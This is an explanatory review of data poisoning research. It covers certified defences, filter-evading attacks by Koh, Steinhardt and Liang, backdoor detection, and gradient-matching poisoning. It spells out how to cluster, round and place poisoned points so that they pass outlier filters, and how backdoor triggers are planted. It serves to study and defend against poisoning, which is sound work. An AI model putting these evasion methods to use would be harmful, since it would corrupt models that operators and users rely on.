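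Suya and colleagues later measured similar properties on other datasets, along the direction of the clean classifier's weights. They divided the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes, and separately by the width of the feasible set. The distance was 6.25 times the spread for MNIST 1s and 7s and 5.14 times for Dogfish, but only 1.18 times for the Enron email dataset. With 3% poison and no filter, the best attacks raised the SVM's error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST 1s and 7s, 7.9 on Dogfish and 31.9 on Enron.

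Adding sphere and slab filters to Enron raised the ratio of class distance to feasible-set width from 0.01 to 0.11, but attacks still increased the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters. The filters narrowed the feasible set but did not improve the separation between classes. Better features may help more. When Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from increasingly good image networks, both ratios rose and attacks did less damage. These are correlations across a few datasets, though they agree with the theory.

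### When poison moves the filter

A real operator usually has to estimate the class centres from the received data. This makes the filter data-dependent, so the attacker can use some of the poison to change which points pass.

Suppose the filter in the averaging example keeps values within 3 of the mean of everything received, instead of within 3 of zero. An attacker who adds 30 values at x moves that mean to 30x/130. The values pass as long as x − 30x/130 is at most 3, so x can be as high as 3.9. The mean then moves to 0.9, compared with 0.69 for 30 values at 3 under the fixed filter. The moved filter also discards any honest value below −2.1, which raises the final average further.

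With many features, the attacker can rotate the slab as well as shift it. On MNIST, Steinhardt and colleagues found an attack that put almost all its poison in one place. This moved the estimated centre of one class and so rotated the line between the centres. The slab now restricted points along a different direction, so the poison could sit far beyond the centre of the other class, well outside the original feasible set.

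| Dataset | Error without poison | Error at 30% poison, true centres | Error at 30% poison, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

The 40% error on MNIST is far above the 7% certified for the fixed filter. That certificate was correct, but it did not cover a filter with estimated centres. With at most 5% poison, the estimated centres moved less, and the calculated limit on the MNIST training loss was only 0.12.

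The limits are also harder to calculate for a data-dependent filter. Whether one poisoned point passes depends on all the others, so the attacker has to choose them together. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that for an SVM with these filters, the worst poison for a given model needs at most four distinct locations. They solved for the locations exactly but randomly sampled the share of poison at each one, which could miss the worst combination. The attack and the upper limit are no longer guaranteed to converge, because mixing two sets of poison that each pass the filter can produce a set that fails.

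A data-dependent filter therefore needs its own security analysis, covering how far the poison can move the filter's rule, which groups of points can then pass and which genuine examples the filter will discard. The filter is itself a small learner, and an ordinary average is one of the easiest things to poison. An operator with enough trusted data can avoid the problem by estimating the centres from that data. Other data-dependent filters have similar weaknesses, and later attacks got coordinated groups of points past five of them.

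### Voting instead of filtering

Some guarantees hold even when poisoned examples look normal. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each and let the models vote. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding or removing an example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

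The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 31 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other animals. If an attacker turns nine "cat" votes into "dog" votes, "cat" still wins by 22 to 21, so the prediction is safe from any nine additions or removals. A tenth switched vote would change the result. In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead, rounded down after an adjustment for ties. Replacing an example counts as two changes because the old and new versions may belong to different parts of the training data.

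It makes no difference where the poisoned points lie, what loss the models use or whether training is convex. But each model learns from only a small part of the data, and accuracy suffers:

| Data and type of attack | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adding or removing images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, adding or removing images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
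| CIFAR-10, adding or removing images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, adding or removing images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, flipping labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Nine images are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The result for label flipping is much better because Levine and Feizi assumed that the images were clean, which let all the models share features learned from the whole dataset without its labels.

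These guarantees are hard to compare with the 2017 bounds. The vote protects individual predictions, even if the attacker designs a different dataset for each one, while Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss. With 3,000 models and 3,900 poisoned images, about 30% of the MNIST 1s and 7s, the attacker could poison every model's part of the training data, and the vote would guarantee nothing. The filter's bound still held at that level, but only if the filter used the true class centres and the learner was convex.

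The vote can also cover more of the pipeline, because its proof works for any deterministic procedure that turns one part of the data into a model. The procedure could include outlier removal, scaling and choosing settings, provided each step uses only that part. Levine and Feizi had to correct training code they adapted because it scaled images with constants computed from the entire training set, so a single poisoned image could have influenced every model. A filter fitted to the whole dataset would create the same problem.

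*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote also protects against backdoors if the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data. The certificate guarantees only that poison does not change the prediction for an input, so if the trigger alone causes a mistake, the prediction stays wrong.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggested why such certificates might be hard to improve much. They conjectured that if the best learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 1,000, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisoned examples. They proved this for several simplified problems, including one with Gaussian classes.

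If the conjecture is true, voting is already close to the best possible method, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically altered copies of the images. The models then needed fewer original images, so the ensemble could have more members without losing accuracy. The certified number of changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a dataset of German traffic signs.

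### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Newer certificates cover different attacks, so no single one is the strongest overall. For label flipping, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the older assumption that one changed label can always flip a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, ties go to the current winner, and each model needs 20 flipped labels to change its vote. The older certificate guarantees the prediction against only three flipped labels. But an attacker has to change four votes, which takes 80 flipped labels, so the prediction is safe against up to 79.

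The method counts the label flips needed to change each model's prediction by using the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, such as an SVM. If the penalty on training mistakes is weak enough, each example's influence on an SVM's prediction has a fixed size, whatever the labels. With two classes, the attacker's best plan is then to flip the most influential labels first, and the defender can count how many flips change the prediction.

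In one CIFAR-10 comparison, this method certified a median of 219 label flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000. A single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi reported a higher median, 392, but they used different models and counted all test images, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones. The new certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. It covers labelling and the final training stage, but assumes that the images and the features extracted from them are clean.

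*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers changes to features, labels and the test input together. Its method trains thousands of models on random samples of the data, with random noise added, and averages their predictions. If 0.5% of the examples are poisoned and each sample consists of 50 random draws, about 78% of the samples contain no poisoned examples. The noise masks small changes in the poisoned examples that are drawn.

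On MNIST 1s and 7s, Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test images against a backdoor attack that altered 2% of the training images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% were altered. The attacker could alter each image only slightly and could not add or delete any. On the full set of ten digits, doubling the permitted change to each image removed almost all the benefit of limiting that change. The guarantee can cover preprocessing that runs separately on each random sample, but not a filter or scaling rule fitted to the whole dataset beforehand.

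Other certificates follow the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) includes a test on a medical image classifier fine-tuned from a pretrained model. With batches of 6,000 images, at least 600 labels per batch had to be wrong before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the pretrained model. When the attacker could alter images instead, small changes to about 500 were enough. The certificate covers only fine-tuning, so the pretrained model has to be clean. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) similarly certifies the few labelled examples used to adapt a large model to a new task, but not the data used to train the large model.

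*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting beyond images to networks of linked items by assigning each link or label to exactly one part. Each link's assignment depends on the features of the items it connects, so those features have to be trustworthy.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats each word or word fragment that a language model produces as a vote among many classes, and calculates how many predictions survive when the attacker must use one poisoned dataset against all of them. This is more realistic than letting the attacker choose a different poisoned dataset for each prediction, and it can give a stronger guarantee for the same models.

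## Coordinated poisoned points that pass the filter

The 2017 certificates covered filters built around class centres, but operators use many other filters, and an attacker may not know which one to expect. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (preprint 2018, journal article 2022), describes attacks designed to pass five common filters at once. In its experiments, poison equal to 3% of the clean training set raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, even with the most effective of the five filters in place.

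### The attacker's problem with the filter included

In a learner-only analysis, the attacker chooses the poisoned points P, and the learner trains on all of D and P. Koh and colleagues put a filter between these two steps:

choose P to maximise the test error of w*, where

β = B(D ∪ P), and

w* is the w that minimises T((D ∪ P) ∩ F_β, w).

B is the procedure that fits the outlier detector, and β is its result, such as the two class centres. β determines the feasible set F_β, which contains the points that pass the filter. Poisoned points can do harm by shifting the detector's limits and, if they pass the filter, by entering the learner's training data.

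This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers simplified it. They assumed that the filter removes no clean data, fitted the detector to the clean data alone so that its limits stay fixed, and replaced the test error with a smoother loss. The result is the usual nested search with an added hard constraint that every poisoned point must lie inside the feasible set. Unlike a soft penalty, this constraint excludes every point outside the limits, however harmful it would be.

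The simplifications apply only to the search. In the tests, the operator fitted each filter to the clean and poisoned data together and removed 5% of each class. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 clean training messages, so the attacker adds about 124 (3%). If all of these pass, the filter removes about 213 clean messages and no poisoned ones.

On Enron, refitting the detector repeatedly during the search, rather than fitting it to clean data alone, raised the error by only a few more percentage points, because the small amount of poison hardly moved the class centres. Refitting mattered more on MNIST 1s and 7s when the poison equalled 30% of the clean set, where the attack added 7.5 percentage points of error with refitting and 1.1 without. The specialised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues had added 39 points at that level, so the newer search was far from finding the worst case.

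### The five filters

All five filters score every point and remove the highest-scoring ones:

- The centre-distance filter is the earlier sphere filter, and the slab filter is the earlier slab. Both now estimate the class centres from all the data.
- The loss filter trains a model on everything received and scores each point by its loss under that model, much like one round of TRIM.
- The SVD filter uses singular-value decomposition to find a small set of directions that account for most of the data. A point's score is the size of the part that these directions can't reproduce.
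- The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance to the fifth-nearest point in the combined data.

None of them uses trusted data, unlike the detectors that Paudice and colleagues tested.

### Placing poisoned points together

Some of these filters are very sensitive to a few points. Suppose the averaging learner has 100 honest values, all within 3 of zero, and a nearest-neighbour filter removes the values farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A single poisoned value at 10 is at least 7 away from its fifth-nearest neighbour, so it stands out. But if the attacker puts six values at 10, each has five neighbours at distance zero, which is the lowest possible score, and the filter removes honest values from the sparse edges instead.

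Grouping the poisoned points also helps them pass two of the other filters. A cluster in an unusual direction makes the SVD filter more likely to include that direction among its main ones. The model inside the loss filter is also more likely to fit the poison, since fitting one point in the cluster means fitting them all.

Class centres are harder to shift. If three poisoned points join 100 genuine ones, the centre moves only about 3% of the way towards them, wherever they are. The attacker therefore relies on the hard constraint to keep the poisoned points within the limits of the centre-distance and slab filters.

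An attacker can group poisoned points without needing more of them when the target is a two-class SVM or logistic regression. Koh and colleagues proved that if an attacker can produce a model with some number of poisoned points, they can produce the same model with no more points than that, placed at only two locations, one for each label.

SVM training stops where the pulls of all the points and of the penalty on large weights cancel out. A point on the correct side of the margin has no pull. Any other point pulls with a force of y·x, its label times its features. Three such points labelled +1 at x₁, x₂ and x₃ pull with a total force of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and so do three copies of their average, so the attacker can replace the three points with the copies. The attacker can do the same for the points labelled −1.

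The average must also pass the filter, which it does if the feasible set for each class is convex, meaning that any point between two allowed points is also allowed. The centre-distance, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets when their settings are fixed. In logistic regression, a point's pull also depends on how badly the model fits it, so the replacement is a weighted average.

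The theorem does not exactly describe a real attack. Its exact solution may require a fractional number of copies, and real filters change when the attacker rearranges the poisoned points, although grouping the points usually makes the filters less strict. The attacker also needs more locations when there are more than two classes. For an SVM with k classes, the general result is k(k − 1) locations, or 90 for the ten digits.

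An operator could also delete duplicates. The attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy, which keeps the points close together without making them identical.

### Turning the solution into whole words

On text data, the attacker has another problem because word counts must be whole numbers. The best poisoned message found by the search may contain a word 2.3 times. The attacker can round this to 3 with probability 0.3 and to 2 otherwise, which keeps the expected count at 2.3. But rounding pushes the points away from the class centre and from each other.

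Suppose the centre is at zero and the ideal point has a count of 0.5 for each of 100 words. Its distance from the centre is √(100 × 0.25), or 5. After rounding, about 50 of the counts are 1 and the rest are 0, so the distance is about √50, or 7.1. A filter with a cut-off of 6 would accept the ideal point but remove most of its rounded versions.

Steinhardt and colleagues had left a safety margin so that rounding would not push poisoned points past the filter's distance limit, but this weakened the attack. Koh and colleagues instead applied the limit to the expected squared distance after rounding. They also used each rounded point two or three times to restore some of the grouping lost in rounding. Without the new limit, the influence attack caused a few percentage points less error on Enron.

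### Three ways to shorten the search

Even with only two locations to find, the attacker still has a nested problem to solve. The three attacks simplify it in different ways.

The influence attack uses the older method of gradient ascent with the Hessian, but keeps the poisoned points within the filter's feasible set. It moves two points and varies the number of copies of each, instead of moving 124 points separately. This makes it faster, but each step still takes a lot of computation, and the search can still get stuck in a local optimum.

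In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model and then looks for poisoned points that will make training produce it. The model's parameters, called decoy parameters, should give a high test error but still fit the clean data reasonably well, because a small amount of poison can't make training produce a model that fits the clean data badly.

To find decoys, the attacker takes test examples that the clean model fits poorly, flips their labels, adds copies of them to the clean data and trains a new model on the result. The clean model already leans towards the flipped labels, so the new model can learn them without losing much accuracy on the clean training data. The attacker can produce a range of decoys to try by varying which examples to flip and how many copies to add.

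The second half of the attack uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the minimum of an optimisation problem. Here they require the gradient of the training loss to be zero at the decoy. Choosing the decoy fixes the clean data's contribution to this gradient, so the poisoned points only have to cancel it. For an SVM, if the number of copies at each location is given, finding these points is a convex problem that standard software can solve quickly.

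In the averaging example, suppose the attacker adds five values, all equal to x, and wants a mean of 0.1. At that mean, the clean data contribute 100 × 0.1 to the gradient and the poison contributes 5 × (0.1 − x). These sum to zero when x = 2.1, which is within the filter's limit of 3. A mean of 0.2 would need x = 4.2, which the filter removes. The closest the attacker can get is a mean of 0.143, with x = 3. Aiming for the unreachable decoy of 0.2 therefore does more damage here than reaching the decoy of 0.1, and Koh and colleagues sometimes saw this effect in their experiments.

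Decoys also help the attacker evade the loss filter. The filter's limits depend on a model trained on the poisoned data, so the attacker can't know them in advance. But if the attack works, that model should be close to the decoy, so the attacker can require every poisoned point to have a low loss under the decoy.

The algorithm behind the 2017 bound repeatedly adds the feasible point that the current model fits worst. When there are few poisoned points, the final model may never fit them, so the loss filter removes them. The min-max attack adapts this algorithm to consider only points with a low loss under a decoy model, which draws the learner towards that decoy.

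| Attack | What it avoids | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Final error on Enron | Error on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Moving every poisoned point separately | 286 minutes | 18.3% | Too slow to run |
| KKT | Tracing how each move changes the trained model | 27 seconds | 22.6% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | The nested search, by using the training loss as the goal | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 29.2% |

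The influence attack was the slowest, even though only it used a graphics processor. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, which already gave an error of 23%. It also handles many classes more easily, because it chooses the label of each new point as it goes. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% with the centre-distance filter and 13.7% with the loss filter.

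### What each filter stopped

Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against the same poisoned dataset and judged the attack by the filter that limited it most, so the final errors on Enron are the lowest that any of the five filters achieved.

The filters did better against attacks that lacked one of the new techniques. The loss filter held the older min-max attack to an error of 10.0%, even after the researchers improved the attack's rounding. An influence attack without grouping stayed within the centre-distance and slab limits, but the loss and SVD filters removed many of its points and kept the error at or below 11%. On Enron, the slab filter lowered the error by only a few percentage points.

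Koh and colleagues describe the filters as defeating all the earlier attacks they tested, which is generous given an error of 10%, more than three times its level without poison. Still, the new techniques more than doubled the error the older min-max attack could cause.

Label flipping did much worse than the new attacks, even though the attacker could flip examples from the test set and add them to the training data. Paudice and colleagues found the opposite on filtered spam data, where the optimal attack ignored the filter. Controlling the features gives an attacker a large advantage if they use it to keep the poisoned points inside the feasible set.

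### Why 3% poison can add 21 points of error

The damage is many times larger than the share of poison, and this depends on how the learner counts mistakes. If a learner simply chose the model with the fewest mistakes on the 4,137 clean and 124 poisoned messages, that model would make at most 124 more mistakes on the clean messages (3% of them) than the best model for the clean data. This is because the best model for the clean data makes at most 124 mistakes on the poison, and the chosen model can't make more mistakes in total than it does.

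An SVM gives the attacker more influence because its loss has no upper limit. Directly minimising the number of mistakes would remove this advantage but is computationally very hard. Koh and colleagues suggest capping the loss as a compromise, but the capped loss is not convex, so an attacker might be able to steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Attackers who know less

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the clean training data, the learner and the exact test set. Knowing the test set is realistic for an attacker who wants particular predictions to be wrong, since they choose the targets, but less realistic for one who wants to damage the spam filter in general. Koh and colleagues therefore repeated the Enron attacks using the clean training data in place of the test data.

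| Attack | Error when the attacker knows the test set | Error when the attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack lost the most effectiveness, probably because it optimises the loss on the test examples directly, while the other two attacks use those examples mainly to build decoys. An attacker with separate validation data from the same source would probably do better, but the researchers didn't test this.

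They also changed the learner without telling the attacker. In one test, the operator trained with a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact minimum, and in another used logistic regression instead of an SVM. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. To pass it, the attacker has to predict which points the learner will fit well, and that prediction is less accurate when the learner isn't the one the attacker expected. A more cautious limit on the loss under the decoy might help the poisoned points pass, but the attack would probably do somewhat less damage.

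### When a stronger penalty helps the attacker

In the Enron tests with the centre-distance filter in place, the error generally rose as the operator strengthened regularisation, the penalty on large weights. The attacks assumed a penalty strength of 0.09, and the operator used strengths from 0.009 to 0.9. The error rose even though regularisation limits how much any single point can change the model, which might be expected to reduce the damage from poisoning.

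The centre-distance filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so the same poisoned points passed at every penalty strength, and the difference must have come from the learner. With a weak penalty, a classifier can fit the poisoned messages by giving a few unusual words large weights, while treating genuine mail much as before. A strong penalty forces it to fit both groups with smaller weights, so fitting the poison worsens its fit to genuine mail.

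At the weakest penalty, the error stayed below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack, so weakening the penalty is not a reliable defence. A stronger penalty sometimes helped the loss filter, because the model no longer fitted some of the poisoned points and the filter removed them.

The result may not carry over to other settings. As Koh and colleagues point out, Demontis and colleagues found in 2019 that poisoning did more damage when the penalty was weaker. Those experiments used no filter and had few training examples relative to the number of features, such as 500 images of handwritten digits. With so little data, a weak penalty lets the model overfit, which the attacker can exploit.

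### Where the attacks may not work

The same methods did less damage on MNIST 1s and 7s and on Dogfish, for which Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated low error limits. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and a straight boundary separates its classes less cleanly. Suya and colleagues later found that the Enron classes were much closer together relative to their spread, which supports the second explanation.

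All the main results are for linear classifiers, where the attacker can predict the outcome of training because there is a single best model. A neural network trained from a different random starting point may end up with different parameters, so poison designed for one training run might fail in the next. Still, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) presents attacks that are effective on neural networks and generate tens of thousands of poisoned points together.

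The five filters also don't cover every defence. For example, a cluster of poison would not get past a nearest-neighbour filter that compares new points only with trusted data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) repeats the warning that clustered poison can easily defeat filters that look for distant points, and proposes removing harmful points during training instead. Koh and colleagues expected better filters to stop their attacks and new attacks to follow, so they argued that every defence should be tested against an attack designed to evade it.

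The attacks are also not designed to evade human inspection. The poisoned points only have to pass an automatic detector, and a person may easily see that their labels are wrong. An attacker can produce almost any set of word counts by sending a list of unrelated words, but someone reading the message would probably notice. In the Enron experiment, poison made up about 2.9% of the combined training set, so an operator who read 100 random messages would expect to see about three poisoned ones.

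## Whether effective poisoning must be detectable

Some researchers argue that any attack strong enough to change a model must leave a trace that a detector could find. Others have built attacks whose poisoned points look like genuine data, though the two groups often mean different things by "detectable". The attacks by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang passed five common filters, but a different filter might have caught them.

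### Five meanings of "detectable"

A claim that poisoning is detectable can mean that:

1. the poisoned points are outliers, far from the genuine data
2. a particular detector catches them
3. the poisoned dataset differs statistically from clean ones
4. a detector could find that difference in a reasonable amount of computing time
5. the defender can remove the poison, not merely raise an alarm.

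An attack can be detectable in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose 100 genuine messages, 50 spam and 50 ham, fall in a region where the two look alike, and an attacker relabels 20 of the ham as spam. Another attacker adds six values of 10 to the averaging learner's 100 genuine values, which all lie within 3 of zero.

| Meaning of "detectable" | 20 flipped labels where spam and ham overlap | Six poisoned values at 10 |
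|---|---|---|
| The poisoned points are outliers | No | Yes, by distance from the honest values |
| A particular detector catches them | A vote among neighbours doesn't | A fixed cut-off of 3 does, but the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour doesn't |
| The dataset differs statistically | Yes, if the defender knows the usual share of spam | Yes |
| Finding the difference is feasible | Yes, if the defender knows where to look | Yes |
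| The defender can remove the poison | Not by picking out the false labels | Yes |

After the flips, 70 of the 100 messages carry a spam label. In a clean batch, the count would typically differ from 50 by only about 5, so 70 clearly suggests tampering. But the defender can't tell which 20 labels are false, because the flipped messages look like genuine spam. Deleting 40 random messages labelled spam would restore an even balance, but about 29 of them would be genuine spam. If the attacker had flipped only four labels, the count would look normal.

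The cluster is easy to remove because no genuine data lies near 10. In email, however, a new spam campaign also arrives as a tight cluster of similar messages, so a defender who finds a cluster may not know whether to delete it.

### Why influence might leave a trace

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents the main argument that effective poison must be detectable. A few poisoned examples can redirect a model trained on a much larger clean dataset only if their combined influence on training is strong. An attacker can disguise how the examples look, but the attack fails without this influence. Defenders should therefore look for signs of influence rather than strange-looking examples.

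This argument holds only if the poison has unusual influence, that influence shows up in something the defender can measure, and genuine examples do not have similar influence.

For the averaging learner, whether the influence is unusual depends on how many points share the work. To move the mean of 100 honest values by 0.1, an attacker can choose from these options, among others:

| Number of poisoned values | Where each must lie |
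|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 |

A single poisoned value has to lie far outside the honest range to have as much influence as a hundred values near 0.2, each of which looks ordinary. The premise that effective poison has a large influence still holds for the hundred values together but not for each one, which is a problem for any filter that scores points one at a time.

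A defender can instead check the average of the whole dataset. Suppose the honest values have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker scatters the hundred poisoned values around 0.2 with the same spread, which shifts the overall average by about 0.1. The average of 200 clean values typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so a shift of 0.1 could easily be chance. With 10,000 honest and 10,000 poisoned values, chance typically accounts for a difference of only about 0.007, and the same shift is unmistakable. This test works only if the defender knows that the honest average is zero.

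More generally, a trained model depends only on its data and on the training procedure, including any randomness in it. If poisoned datasets were statistically identical to clean ones, the resulting models would be too. An attack that reliably changes the model must therefore change the statistics of the dataset. A defender can detect the attack by training a model and checking for the changed behaviour, but has to know which behaviour to check. If a backdoor's trigger is a coloured patch of 3 × 3 pixels, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible patches, so the defender may have no practical way to find the statistical difference.

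The premise about genuine examples is the weakest. The first messages from a new spam campaign, for example, should have a lot of influence. And if a model is almost undecided about an email, a few ordinary examples can change how it classifies that email.

### A proof that relies on clean data

In January 2025, Esfandiari and colleagues proved that an effective backdoor attack is always detectable, for a particular definition of "effective". The defender has a dataset known to be clean and a later version that an attacker may have altered. The attacker can have unlimited computing power, while the defender's test runs in a reasonable time. The test checks one image at a time:

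1. Train one model on each dataset.
2. For each possible label, calculate a p-value under each model. This is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly as the image fits this one, so a low p-value means that the label is implausible.
3. Keep the lower of each label's two p-values.
4. Flag the image if none of these is above a threshold ε, because then no label is plausible under both models.

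Suppose a photo shows a fighter jet with the magenta square that triggers the label "airliner":

| | Fighter jet | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| p-value under the clean dataset | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| p-value under the poisoned dataset | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Lower of the two | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With ε at 0.05, the test flags the photo. If both datasets were clean, the correct label would be implausible under each model at most 5% of the time. Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability of a false flag is at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. This calculation treats the datasets as independent, although one is an altered copy of the other. Without independence, the limit is 10%, the sum of the two 5% limits.

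The result follows largely from the definition. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective if, at some threshold, the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the poisoned dataset and is implausible under the clean one. The two models then share no plausible label, which is the condition the test detects.

A less clear-cut attack can still fool a model. If the poisoned dataset gave "fighter jet" a p-value of 0.30 and "airliner" 0.40, the model would favour "airliner". The test would flag the photo only if ε were at least 0.30, and at that threshold the theorem's upper bound on false flags is 51% of clean images. The guarantee is therefore weak for subtle attacks. It also covers only classification and attackers who alter existing examples, not those who add new ones.

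Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on 500 triggered and 500 clean images that neither model had seen in training. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.05:

| Training images altered | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

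The test worked well once the attack almost always succeeded. At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack succeeded more than half the time, but the test missed nearly half of the triggered images. The experimenters picked new random images to alter in each pass through the data, so the model saw many more different poisoned images than you would expect from the percentages.

Flagging a triggered image can keep it from fooling the deployed model and warn the operator about the dataset, but it doesn't show which training images to delete. The defender also needs enough clean data to train a good comparison model, so the test, like the 2018 outlier filter, is useful only if adding the newer data improves the model.

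### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

A defender with only a little trusted data can examine the trained model instead. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) proposes a detector that first repairs a copy of the suspect model by fine-tuning it on trusted images while pushing its internal features away from the original's. The detector then searches for a pattern that makes the original predict a chosen class while the repaired copy still classifies correctly. If it finds a pattern that does this reliably, the original probably has a backdoor.

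The search follows gradients, so it doesn't have to try every possible patch. An older method, Neural Cleanse, searched in a similar way without a repaired copy and often found patterns that fool clean models too, such as one that resembled an airplane.

Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisoned images and measured how well the detector could tell backdoored models from clean ones. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing.

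| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poison made these attacks easier to detect, whereas in the averaging example it made the attack harder to detect. The averaging attacker kept the damage fixed by weakening each point as more were added. In these attacks, every added image carried the full trigger, so the combined influence grew.

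An attack that poisoned five images in a dataset of 50,000 usually worked, and the detector could barely distinguish it from no attack. But small attacks were easier to repair. Removing a backdoor planted with ten images lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two for a backdoor planted with 2,000 images. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair.

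The defender can therefore repair every model without first deciding whether it is poisoned. With trusted data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, repair cut the success rate of all six attacks tested to below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. On ImageNet, this required trusted data equal to 2.5% of the training set.

Two further attacks, designed to get around these defences, did better. One split the trigger into eight pieces, put a single piece on each poisoned image and used several pieces together after training. It still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, although the detector found it easily. The other required control of the training process, which goes beyond data poisoning. It confined the backdoor to a small part of the model's parameters and still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detector's AUC was at most 0.66.

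The ImageNet results are less certain than those for CIFAR-10. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models for each ImageNet setting, and they poisoned existing clean models by fine-tuning instead of training from scratch.

### Many small changes in the same direction

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attack can work without a trigger or an obvious outlier. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one photo of an otter as a dog. Training on that photo with the label "dog" would teach the model the mistake, but the false label would be easy to spot. The paper's method, gradient matching, slightly changes correctly labelled dog photos so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled otter photo. Training on the changed photos then teaches the model to classify the otter as a dog, even though the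 otter photo is not in the training data.

Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks newly trained on the resulting dataset gave the target the false label 90% of the time. On ImageNet, they altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

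Outlier filters were almost no better than random guessing at finding the altered images. In the trained network's internal features, these images lay about as far from the centre of their class as clean ones did. Their labels were also correct, so checking labels would not have helped.

Geiping and colleagues tried differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of each example. This made the attack less successful, which supports part of the argument about influence. But pushing the attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, because the noise also obscured what the model could learn from genuine examples.

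The attack did leave a trace in the gradients. When a network trained on clean data, its training gradient came to point away from the direction that would teach the false label. With the poison, the gradient stayed slightly aligned with that direction. But a defender would have to know the target photo and the false label to measure this.

Esfandiari and colleagues later showed that the attack is easier to detect once the defender has the target photo. Their test compares how a clean model and a poisoned model classify that photo, so it doesn't need to find any of the altered training images. They trained 100 pairs of these models, and the test missed 9% of the attacks and raised false alarms 3% of the time. The attack succeeded in only 35% of these runs.

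### When poison could be natural

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued that a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data. Suppose an attacker stamps a magenta square on genuine airliner photos without changing their labels. A photo agency that specialises in airliners and uses a magenta square as its logo could produce exactly the same dataset. Nothing in the dataset could then reveal whether there had been an attack, and a model trained on it would learn to associate the square with airliners either way.

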